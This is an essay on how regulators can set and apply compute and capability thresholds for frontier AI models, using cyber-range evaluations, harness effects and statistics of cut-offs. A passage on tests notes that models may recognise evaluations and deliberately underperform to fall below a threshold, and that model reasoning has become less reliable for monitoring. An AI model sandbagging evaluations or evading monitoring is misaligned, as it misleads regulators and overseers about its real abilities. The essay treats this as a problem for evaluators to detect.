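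A regulator could include the compute used to run a model in the total, but the total would then depend on the user as well as the model. The same model might fall below the threshold for someone who asks it short questions and above it for a company that lets it work for days. The developer could therefore no longer report the total before release.

Developers can also improve the software around a model. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, in which Anthropic connects its Claude model to programming tools. The tools make Claude much more capable at programming without changing its training compute.

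Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) observe in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, a submission to California from staff at the Institute for Law & AI, that if two models use the same amount of computing at the time of use, the one with more training compute tends to do better. This is a fair defence of training compute as a rough guide across many models, but a weaker one for comparing two particular models, because one developer may have trained its model to use extra time well and the other may not have.

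### Where to put the line

As training budgets grow, more models exceed a fixed compute threshold. Rijo reports that Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP in June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 such models by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26, the threshold used in some US state laws. It also forecasts that the number of models added each year will keep increasing.

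Erben and colleagues therefore recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They wanted it to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and to be reviewed twice a year. One of their proposals is to tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for instance by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. Based on the forecast for 2028, a fixed threshold of 10^26 would soon cover far more than 20 models, although many would be out of date by then.

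Whether to raise or lower the compute threshold depends on its purpose. If the regulator wants early warning of new dangers, it can raise the threshold as training runs grow and focus on the leading models. If it wants to test every model with a given ability, it has to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Suppose the first model to reach that ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a rival model could match it with about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would leave all three rival models untested.

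Treating comparable models alike requires lowering the compute threshold over time, but this quickly becomes impractical. If the threshold fell by a factor of three every year while the largest training runs grew four- or fivefold, it would soon cover a large share of the market, including many harmless models.

### Critics and defenders of compute lines

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds as governments have designed them are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues, in part, that small models now often outperform much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters.

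Comparing the two models by parameter count overstates the gap in compute, because the smaller model was trained on more data. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion. By the standard formula, training took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and about 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Falcon therefore used about five times as much compute and still performed worse, which supports Hooker's conclusion but makes the example less dramatic.

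Hooker also objects that no government has justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, occur in models far below either threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest that the EU probably chose 10^25 to capture the most advanced models at the time, a reason that does not connect the number to any amount of harm.

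She also complained that laws did not specify how to count FLOP, which left loopholes. The Commission's 2025 guidelines address much of this, but Erben and colleagues warn that each new definition gives developers a reason to find designs that comply on paper while defeating its purpose.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks compute's limited role as a first filter, and they think no other measure fills that role as well. Developers can calculate compute cheaply and early, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing how the model works. Test results are a better guide to risk, but they aren't available before training.

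They also argue that compute is hard to evade, because a developer that uses less of it normally gets a weaker model. This is true if the developer keeps the same methods, but distillation lets it copy much of a stronger model's ability with far less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and the reuse of existing models among the ways to stay below a compute threshold entirely. A developer may do so without any wish to evade the law. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that start-ups, universities and Chinese companies cut off from advanced chips already have strong reasons to save compute.

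Weil and colleagues accept that any compute threshold will become obsolete. They compare these thresholds to speed limits, which are useful even though nothing special happens between 65 and 66 miles an hour. They consider regular updating perhaps the most important part of an AI law, and note that the final text of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, allowed updates only for inflation. They recommend scheduled reviews by a named body with enough expertise, and a clause stating the law's purpose so that officials can't extend it to ordinary chatbots.

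Hooker would go further and replace the fixed compute threshold with one set automatically at a percentile of the models released each year. She would also combine compute with measures of performance in a single risk index. A percentile would keep the regulator's workload steadier, but it would make a model's treatment depend on its competitors. A model in the top 5% one year might fall outside it the next, even if its abilities hadn't changed. The performance measures are more promising, and defenders of compute thresholds also want to combine compute with tests.

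The two sides disagree less about the evidence than their conclusions suggest. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Hooker is right that it can't be used to decide how dangerous a model is, but a regulator still needs some way to choose models before tests are available, as Heim and Koessler argue. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken only gradually, and that prediction has held up less well. Within a year, reasoning models had made their advice to ignore later training look out of date, and Heim co-wrote the 2025 study that recommended counting it.

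### Compute as a filter and as a test of similarity

A compute threshold works best as early notice that a developer is about to train a large model. The regulator can then prepare tests and check the developer's security during training. The most capable models will probably continue to come from companies that spend heavily on computing, as Epoch AI expects.

Models below the compute threshold should also be able to qualify for the list. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, which may indicate a hidden training run. Distillation or better methods could also explain the performance, and would be equally good reasons to test the model. The regulator could run quick, inexpensive tests on new models and add any that score close to a model already on the list. DeepSeek-V3 would then have joined Llama 3.1 405B on the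 list without a special decision by officials. The EU can reach the same result by designation, but a standing rule would depend less on which models attract attention.

Even an accurate count of training compute can't show that two models are comparable. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B had similar test scores despite an elevenfold difference in compute, while o1 was far better than GPT-4o at mathematics with perhaps a tenth more compute. A rule that counted models as similar when their training compute was close would therefore treat the first pair as different and the second pair as alike.

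This problem is worse for rules about dangerous abilities, because those rules concern particular skills. Erben and colleagues report that compute is somewhat related to average performance across many tasks but does not reliably predict performance on any one of them. A regulator that wants to know whether two models are comparable at hacking therefore has to test both.

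## Measuring models so that their results can be compared

A regulator can compare two models' hacking skills only if both take the same test under the same conditions, because small changes in those conditions can greatly change the scores. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games, with software adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the test's standard software.

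### A test protocol

The tasks should test the ability that the capability threshold describes, because two models can be equal at one skill and far apart at a closely related one. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, compares GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The two were almost level at evasion, with average success rates of 52% and 51%. GPT-6 Astra led by 100% to 94% in simulated network attacks, and by 100% to 85% in finding and exploiting software flaws. If models within five points of each other count as comparable, these two are comparable only at evasion. If a threshold concerned evasion but testers used the exploitation tasks, they could put two models that are equally good at evasion on different sides of it.

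Testers must also choose which tools to give a model. A language model only produces text, so testers connect it to a harness, software that lets it run commands, see the results and keep notes. The American consultancy Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how well they attacked a network. Claude Mythos scored 80, GPT-5.6 Sol 46 and Claude Sonnet 5 13. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, the company then paired Sonnet 5 with an attack harness, and the result undercut the ranking. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". This finding also makes unequal tools a serious problem, since a model with a good harness will look more dangerous than an equally able one without it.

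Testers also have to limit how much computing each attempt may use. They can set the limit in tokens, money or hours, but models differ in price, speed and the number of tokens they need. Two models that would both eventually finish a task can therefore get different scores if one reaches the limit before finishing.

Testers should turn safeguards off when measuring a model's ability. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get around cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A tester who left the safeguards on might conclude from these refusals that Astra was worse at hacking. A second test with safeguards on is still useful for judging what ordinary users can get from the model, as long as the tester reports the two results separately.

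Even with equal tools and budgets, testers may be better at bringing out one model's abilities than another's. A developer knows which prompts suit its own model, while an outside tester may have only a few days to find out. But a developer that hopes for a low score has little reason to try hard. The protocol could first require a common setup for every model, then give testers the same number of working days to improve each model's score with better prompts, tools or extra training.

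Each test also needs many runs, because luck affects the result. Suppose two models each have a 30% chance of completing an attack, and each makes ten attempts. They will succeed the same number of times only about one time in five.

The final report should give the number of runs and a range for the true success rate. Using a standard 95% interval, three successes in ten runs are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and even 12 successes in 12 are consistent with a rate as low as 74%. These ranges matter most when a model scores near a cut-off. The protocol should also specify in advance how to count a run that stops because the testers' equipment fails. Otherwise, one tester might discard the run while another counts it as a failure, which would give two equally successful models different scores.

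### ARC-AGI-3 with two setups

ARC-AGI-3's organisers have documented unusually well how changing the setup affects results, though the benchmark doesn't test a dangerous ability. The model plays turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score also depends on how many actions it takes compared with human players.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses. The adapted harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. The table shows some of the results for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at different settings for how much it reasons. Costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

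| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapted harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Changing the setting moved the score by as much as 45 points with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapted one. The adapted harness also cost less at every setting, so the extra performance did not come from a bigger budget. Much of what the standard harness measured must have been the model's skill at writing notes for itself.

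Whether GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra count as comparable also depends on the harness. Mowshowitz quotes the later model's official scores as 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapted one. The two models' best scores are therefore 7.6 points apart with the standard harness and 0.1 points apart with the adapted one. A regulator with a five-point margin would call them comparable only with the adapted harness, and that result may only mean that the test had become too easy for both.

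Comparing scores from the two different setups is worse. Suppose a rival's model scores 75% with the standard harness. It is 4.7 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra if both use that harness, but appears to be 25 points behind if the regulator uses OpenAI's score from the adapted harness.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies with the same minimal tools, and the adapted harness to show what a model can do with features its developer designed for it. It now publishes both results with clear labels. It also tried a third setup that let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, and the model built a maze solver and other tools for particular games.

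For a dangerous ability, the regulator should give more weight to a model's results with the best setup, because attackers will look for that setup. But a developer with little money may not have built a good harness, which would make its model look safer than it is. Outsiders can build one later, especially for an open-weight model. The regulator should therefore test every model with good harnesses from elsewhere as well as its developer's own.

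### The UK's cyber ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, once relied mostly on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find hidden data. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, describes these as too simple and unrealistic for testing advanced models, partly because they rarely include defenders' monitoring. The institute began building cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker must link many steps together.

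The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a test called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. Testers directed the models to attack, gave them access to the network and allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the token limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

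The average number of steps is a rough measure. TechInformed points out that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. The six-step gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 may therefore understate the difference between them.

According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. Two versions with the same public name may therefore not be comparable, so testers have to record exactly which version they used.

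The institute also tested GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model that stayed on sale while Fable 5 was offline. The news site gentic.news reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. The institute's April report put Mythos Preview at 73% on the expert challenges, and the article about Mythos Preview's newer version lists three successes for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones. By either Mythos Preview score, the two models were within three points on the expert challenges.

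This somewhat supports Anthropic's complaint about unequal treatment, since GPT-5.5 was publicly available and performed about as well on these challenges as a model that Anthropic had withheld. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Fable 5 ran on the newer Mythos 5.

Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far, took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and that, unlike in The Last Ones, the designers planted no route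 for an attacker to find.

The institute tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards off and no internet access. The table includes the results from the easier ranges, which are not directly comparable.

| Model | Range | Successful attempts | Median cost and time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Limit of 100 million tokens per attempt |
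| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | No successes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | $429, 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | $168, 15.4 hours |

An unrelated equipment fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Several headlines used that cost, although it was far from typical.

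The two Astra models tie on success rate only because the budget was large enough for both. If the institute had stopped each attempt at $200, GPT-6.2 Astra would still have succeeded in at least half of its runs, because its median cost was below that. GPT-6 Astra would have succeeded in fewer than half. A regulator concerned about cheap, frequent attacks might reasonably treat the models differently, while one concerned about attacks by well-funded states would probably treat them alike.

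The result also depends on a configuration error that, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the testers intended. The models had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. If the error affected all three models equally, it barely weakens the comparison between them. It matters more for a threshold defined as breaking into a well-defended network unaided, because the test started partway through that task. The institute plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately in the next version.

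Zero Energy had automated defences but nobody watching for intruders, so the results can't show whether the models would have escaped notice. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The institute, however, thinks its own results support OpenAI's Critical rating, which requires attacks on hardened systems. The findings need not conflict, since the testers used different targets and may have meant different things by "hardened".

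The institute expects to test other companies' models. Until it does, Zero Energy can't show whether Anthropic's best models are comparable to OpenAI's.

### Comparing models that took different tests

Many pairs of models have never been tested on the same benchmark, or standard set of test tasks. A common scale can help compare them by estimating both the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index does this using scores from 41 benchmarks. If one model has been tested on two benchmarks, its scores help show which is harder, and therefore how to compare a model tested only on the first with a model tested only on the second.

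The method comes from item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, starts from a simple assumption. A model's score rises roughly in a straight line with its ability, until the benchmark becomes too easy or too hard to reveal any difference. A smooth S-shaped curve captures this:

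**Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))**

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how quickly scores rise as ability increases. If ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. For a single task, the same formula gives the chance of success.

Suppose one model has an ability of 150 and another 155, and *a* is 0.2. (These figures are invented.) Their expected scores depend on the difficulty of the benchmark:

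| Benchmark difficulty | Model at 150 | Model at 155 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 98% | 99% | 1 point |
| 150 | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| 170 | 2% | 5% | 3 points |

The difference in ability is the same in every row. A regulator with a five-point margin would call the models comparable on the easy and hard benchmarks but different on the middle one. The regulator should therefore choose tests whose difficulty is close to the capability threshold, or state the margin on the common scale.

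METR's time horizons measure ability in a more familiar unit. METR introduced them in 2025, using tasks that it had also timed skilled people doing. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The curve has a similar form:

**Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × log₂(H ÷ T)))**

*H* is the model's time horizon, *T* is how long the task takes a person, and *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model with an eight-hour horizon and a *b* of 1 has an 88% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 12% chance of completing a 32-hour one. If *b* is 0.5, the chances are 73% and 27%. Two models can therefore have the same horizon even though one is more than twice as likely to complete a 32-hour attack.

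Time horizons suit thresholds based on how long tasks take people, such as the earlier example of one set between one-hour and ten-hour hacking tasks. But METR's tasks are mostly software work, so a model's usual horizon may be longer or shorter than its horizon for hacking. The regulator would need to time skilled hackers on suitable tasks and draw a separate curve. It would also have to decide whose time counts, since an expert may be much faster than a novice at the same task.

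The Epoch index is more useful for choosing which models get a full evaluation. Epoch AI also converts index values into expected scores on particular benchmarks, which helps show what a gap between two models means. But the index can't make scores from mismatched tests comparable, and Epoch AI lists better infrastructure for like-for-like scores among the work still to be done.

A single general score can also hide a dangerous ability in one area. If 2 of 41 benchmarks concerned hacking, and a developer improved its model by 40 points on those two and nowhere else, a plain average of all 41 would rise by only about two points. The Epoch index is more sophisticated than an average, but it still reduces each model's ability to one number, so it can largely hide an unusual strength in one area.

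Statisticians can instead score each model separately on several abilities, such as mathematics and hacking, if they have enough good tests of each. A general score is still informative because many abilities improve together. According to gentic.news, the institute has warned that hacking skills are emerging from general improvements in AI. A high general score is therefore a good reason to test a model for hacking, but a cut-off for hacking must be based on a test of hacking itself.

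### Saturated tests, leaked answers and models that recognise a test

A test is saturated once the best models get nearly everything right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test that had helped compare GPT-5.6 Sol with Mythos Preview in June. A later model that also scores 100% could be equal to GPT-6 Astra or much better.

According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the same model scored only 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months. The new version leaves plenty of room to compare strong models, but it doesn't show why the score fell. The recent flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about some of the older ones during training.

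Leaked test items are a common problem because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet. If the answers to a public test are in one model's training data but not another's, two equally able models can get very different scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says the organisers report the best scores only on tasks they have not published, to reduce this risk. Even then, testers usually have to send the tasks to the developer's computers to test a closed model. A regulator can limit the damage by writing new tasks for each round, or by comparing a model's results on old tasks with its results on new ones of similar difficulty. (Keeping a test secret, as the NSA does, also makes its results harder to contest.)

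Models may also behave differently if they infer that they are being tested. A model might follow its rules more carefully than it would in ordinary use, or perform worse than it could. Either can mislead a regulator, but underperformance matters more for a capability threshold. If only one of two equally able models underperforms, it may fall below the threshold and be exempt from duties that apply to the other.

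Testers can make the test look more like ordinary work and vary the clues that might reveal it as a test. They can also train the model further on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps suspiciously. Reading the model's written reasoning may help, though OpenAI has reported that Astra's reasoning became less reliable for monitoring. None of these methods is certain to work, so a low score from a model that often recognises tests deserves less trust.

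### What a failed test can show

A successful attack is strong evidence that a model can carry it out, at least in the conditions of the test. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may have had too little time or a poor harness. The institute calls the Astra models' results "a floor, not a ceiling". Thesis9 also reports the institute's view that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or tokens, or with different prompts.

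In April, for example, Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a range meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first. The AI Security Institute therefore warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at industrial attacks. A newer version of the model later completed the range. That doesn't prove the April version could have done so, but a regulator that had treated the first result as evidence of safety would soon have had to reconsider.

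Repeated failures can rule out a high success rate, but even a low one may be dangerous. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true chance of success could be as high as about 26%, using a one-sided 95% limit. After 100 straight failures, the limit falls to about 3%. With a 3% chance per attempt, an attacker who could try 100 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 100 attempts would cost about $17,000. On a real network, the early failures might alert the defenders, which would make repeated attempts less useful.

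A test never proves a model safe, but neither do the other ways to set a threshold. Training compute can't show that a model lacks an ability, because some small models have matched larger ones, and a developer's own judgment usually depends on similar tests. Evaluations at least measure the ability the rule covers, and other testers can repeat them.

Failures are also more informative on easier tasks. A model that can't complete the first few steps of The Last Ones, even with good tools and a generous budget, is very unlikely to break into a well-defended network, but one that fails only at the last step of Zero Energy is much harder to judge. Testers should therefore include tasks below the capability threshold, report how far each model got, and check why it stopped, since a model that ran out of tokens might succeed with a larger budget.

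Two models can both score near zero on a test that is too hard, even if one is more capable than the other. To tell whether they are similar, the regulator has to find tasks that each can complete some of the time.

A failed test is best used as evidence about one version of a model, with particular tools and a stated budget. Booz Allen's experience with Sonnet 5 suggests that new software can make such a result outdated even if the model stays the same. When someone publishes a much better harness, the regulator should retest every model that was close to the threshold, including those from companies that have attracted little attention.

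## Fixing the cut-off and checking that similar models fall on the same side

Even if testers give two models the same tasks, tools and budget, chance still affects the scores. With a cut-off, a small chance difference in scores can lead to the models being regulated very differently. A regulator can make this less frequent and less serious, but can't prevent it entirely.

### How often a cut-off separates equal models

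Suppose the cut-off is 70%, and two models would each solve 68% of all possible tasks of a certain kind. Testers give each model 100 such tasks. If the tasks are independent, the typical chance error in each score, known as the standard error, is:

**√(0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 points**

The cut-off is 2 points above the models' true ability, or 0.43 standard errors. On a normal curve, about a third of results lie at least that far above the average, so each model has about a one-in-three chance of scoring above the cut-off. The cut-off separates the models if one scores above it and the other doesn't, which can happen in two ways:

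**2 × 0.334 × 0.666 ≈ 44%**

With 1,000 tasks, the standard error falls to 1.5 points. Each model then scores above the cut-off about 9% of the time, and the cut-off separates them about 16% of the time. (The normal curve is an approximation. For 100 tasks, the exact figure is 47% if a score of exactly 70 counts as crossing and 42% if it doesn't, so the rule should specify which.)

Real tasks are rarely independent. Ten hacking tasks built around the same software may all depend on one skill, so a model that fails one will probably fail others. If tasks come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of *r*, then *n* tasks are only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones:

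**Effective number of tasks = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)**

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 tasks are worth only about 357.

| Tasks | Chance that one 68% model scores above 70% | Chance of separating two such models | The same, with related groups of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 44% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| 2,100 | 2% | 5% | 21% |
| 10,000 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 1% |

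Evaluators' data usually have several layers, with repeated attempts at each task, tasks within subdomains, and subdomains within domains. UK AISI, the British institute behind the cyber ranges, finds that evaluators often overlook this structure. Its statistical method, HiBayES, accounts for these layers when estimating ability and uncertainty.

Another kind of correlation helps, and it arises when both models are tested on the same tasks. They will tend to struggle with the same ones, so their scores will rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.5, the cut-off would separate the models about 30% of the time instead of 44%. Using the same tasks for every model is therefore an easy way to treat models more equally, although an unusually hard set would still make them all look less capable than they are.

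### Retests, equivalence tests and stepped duties

The most obvious remedy is to use more tasks, but this becomes expensive because halving the standard error takes four times as many. GPT-6 Astra's successful attempts on the Zero Energy range had a median cost of $429. At that price, 2,100 attempts would cost about $900,000, and they would all be repeats of one task. More tasks also don't help when two models' true ability is exactly at the cut-off, because each still has an even chance of scoring above it and they fall on opposite sides half the time.

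Choosing better tasks can reduce this expense. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a simple model in which a score of 50% on a hard mathematics test gives an AI model's ability to within about 0.75 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while a score of 95% gives it only to within about 4 points because the test is too easy for that AI model.

A regulator can use a retest band to reserve most of the testing for models near the cut-off. It might give every model 100 tasks, then give 1,000 new tasks to any model that scores between 60% and 80%. The two models with a true ability of 68% would have about a 16% chance of landing on opposite sides of the cut-off, almost the same as if every model had taken the 1,000-task test. A model with a true ability of 50% would need the retest only about 2% of the time.

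The main drawback of retesting is delay, so the rule must specify which duties apply during the retest. It must also require retests on both sides of the cut-off. If only developers with high scores could request a retest, and one low score exempted a model, a model that truly solves 72% of tasks would escape the duties about 70% of the time with three 100-task tests.

**Equivalence tests.** An ordinary significance test asks whether there is good evidence that two models differ. A lack of such evidence doesn't show that they are equal, because the test may have been too small. When Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, it treated an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was significantly better, and found an average lag of four months. When it required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The looser standard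 is reasonable for describing a trend, but in a regulation it would reward imprecise tests, because they would make more models seem equal.

An equivalence test presumes that two models differ until the data show they are close. The regulator sets a margin in advance, say five points, and calculates a 90% interval for the difference between the two models. It accepts them as equivalent only if the whole interval lies within five points of zero. With 100 independent tasks per model, the interval extends about 11 points either way, so no such pair could pass. With 1,000 tasks each, two truly equal models would pass about 55% of the time, and raising that to 80% takes about 1,500 tasks each.

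An equivalence test is too demanding to run on every pair of models on the market, but it suits disputes. A developer whose model scored just above the cut-off could name a rival's model just below it and ask for the test. If the two passed, the regulator would have to treat them alike. The regulator should compare other models only with those that crossed the cut-off on their own scores. Otherwise each added model could bring in a slightly weaker one, and the duties would spread down the whole market.

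**Separate lines for entering and leaving.** Developers update their models often, and a model near the cut-off may move in and out of a tier as it is retested. With a single cut-off at 70%, a model with a true ability of 70% would change status in half of all tests. If models instead enter the tier above 73% and leave it only below 67%, the chance of a change falls to about 2% per test on a 1,000-task test. This gives developers and customers more certainty, but it makes a model's treatment depend on its history. Two models that both score 70% today may have different duties because one of them once scored 74%.

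The regulator can also make the consequences of a split less severe by spreading duties over several steps. Suppose a single cut-off at 70% brings duties that cost a developer $100 million. With 100 tasks, the two 68% models' costs differ by about $44 million on average. If the regulator spreads the same duties over four steps, at 55%, 65%, 75% and 85%, each adding $25 million, the average difference falls to about $13 million. The models are split slightly more often, about 48% of the time, but they are usually only one step apart.

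The Frontier Model Forum describes a cyber threshold as a point at which a model may need further assessment, stronger safeguards or both. A regulator could require the assessment at a lower score and the safeguards at a higher one, but this would make the rule more complicated and add more boundaries to argue over.

Stepped duties are probably the most valuable of these remedies because they help even when two models are exactly at a threshold and no amount of testing can show which side they belong on. They work well with a retest band before the most expensive step.

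### The cost of each kind of mistake

A regulator can miss a dangerous model or restrict a harmless one. If missing a dangerous model costs *M* and restricting a harmless one costs *R*, restriction has the lower expected cost when:

**Probability that the model is dangerous > R ÷ (M + R)**

If failing to restrict a dangerous model is as harmful as restricting a safe one, the regulator should restrict any model that is more likely than not to be dangerous. If it is nine times as harmful, the regulator should restrict any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous.

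The regulator must then convert this probability into a cut-off score. Suppose a model is dangerous if its true success rate on the kind of task being tested is at least 70%, and the regulator has no other evidence about it. On a 100-task test, a model that scores 64% has about a 10% chance of being dangerous, so the cut-off should be 64%. With 1,000 tasks, the cut-off can rise to 68%. A longer test therefore lets the regulator restrict fewer harmless models without accepting more risk. If restricting a harmless model were nine times as bad as missing a dangerous one, the cut-off on the 100-task test would be about 76%.

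The right cut-off also depends on the duty it triggers. Suppose missing a dangerous model costs $100 million, a further test costs $1 million and withdrawing a harmless model costs $100 million. The further test is then justified when the probability that the model is dangerous reaches about 1%, and withdrawal when it reaches about 50%. On the 100-task test, those probabilities correspond to scores of 59% and 70%. This supports stepped duties, with cheap precautions required at much lower scores than expensive ones.

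*R* is easy to get wrong because it includes more than the developer's lost sales. The Frontier Model Forum points out that many cyber abilities are also useful to defenders, and that companies have to weigh those benefits. *M* is lower for a newcomer if a comparable model is already on sale, but setting a higher cut-off for newcomers would have the same drawback as using current models as the baseline. The regulator should estimate *R* and *M* once for each ability and apply the same cut-off to every model that has it.

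Moving the cut-off changes which equally capable models it separates, but doesn't reduce the number. A cut-off of 64% would rarely separate two models with true scores of 75%, but it would separate two models with true scores of 62% about 45% of the time.

### Fixed lines and lines that follow the best model

A fixed capability threshold covers more models every year. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A threshold of 155 would have covered only the best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, in December 2025, but 20 models by mid-August 2026.

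A regulator could cover fewer models by including only those within five points of the best. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, that cut-off would have been about 157.5. Kimi K3 scored 157.3, so the rule would not have covered it. Yet it was more capable than GPT-5.3 Codex, the best model in the world that February, which scored 156.2 and would have been covered at the time.

A threshold set relative to the best model also tends to exempt open-weight models, which can't be withdrawn once released. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the best closed one, so a rule covering only models within five points of the best would usually have missed it. Open-weight models also lag in hacking. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the top open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3, matched the level the best closed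 models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The cut-off can also be a date that moves forward over time. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. They want to slow AI development and give safety work more time. An age limit is simple to check, but it treats comparable models differently if they finished training at different times. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra score 158.6 and 158.9 on the Epoch index. If we use release dates to approximate when training ended, a nine-month limit would let OpenAI automate research with the first from December 2026 and with the second only from April 2027.

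Lifland and colleagues regard this rule as an imperfect proxy for risk. Ideally, they would cap each company's risk directly, for example at less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside assessors enforcing the limit. They acknowledge that such assessments are subjective, which makes them easier for a careless or hostile government to misuse.

A fixed line is better if the purpose is to control a particular danger, because an ability doesn't become less harmful when a stronger model appears. The regulator may raise the line if defences improve and the same ability causes less harm, but it should then raise it for every model at once. A moving line is better for deciding where to spend a limited testing budget.

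### One test or several

A rule can cover models that score above the cut-off on any one of several tests, or only those that do so on more than one. Suppose three tests measure the same ability, each has a 10% chance of flagging a harmless model and a 10% chance of missing a dangerous one, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Harmless models restricted | Dangerous models missed | Equal harmless pairs separated | Equal dangerous pairs separated |
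|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single test | 10% | 10% | 18% | 18% |
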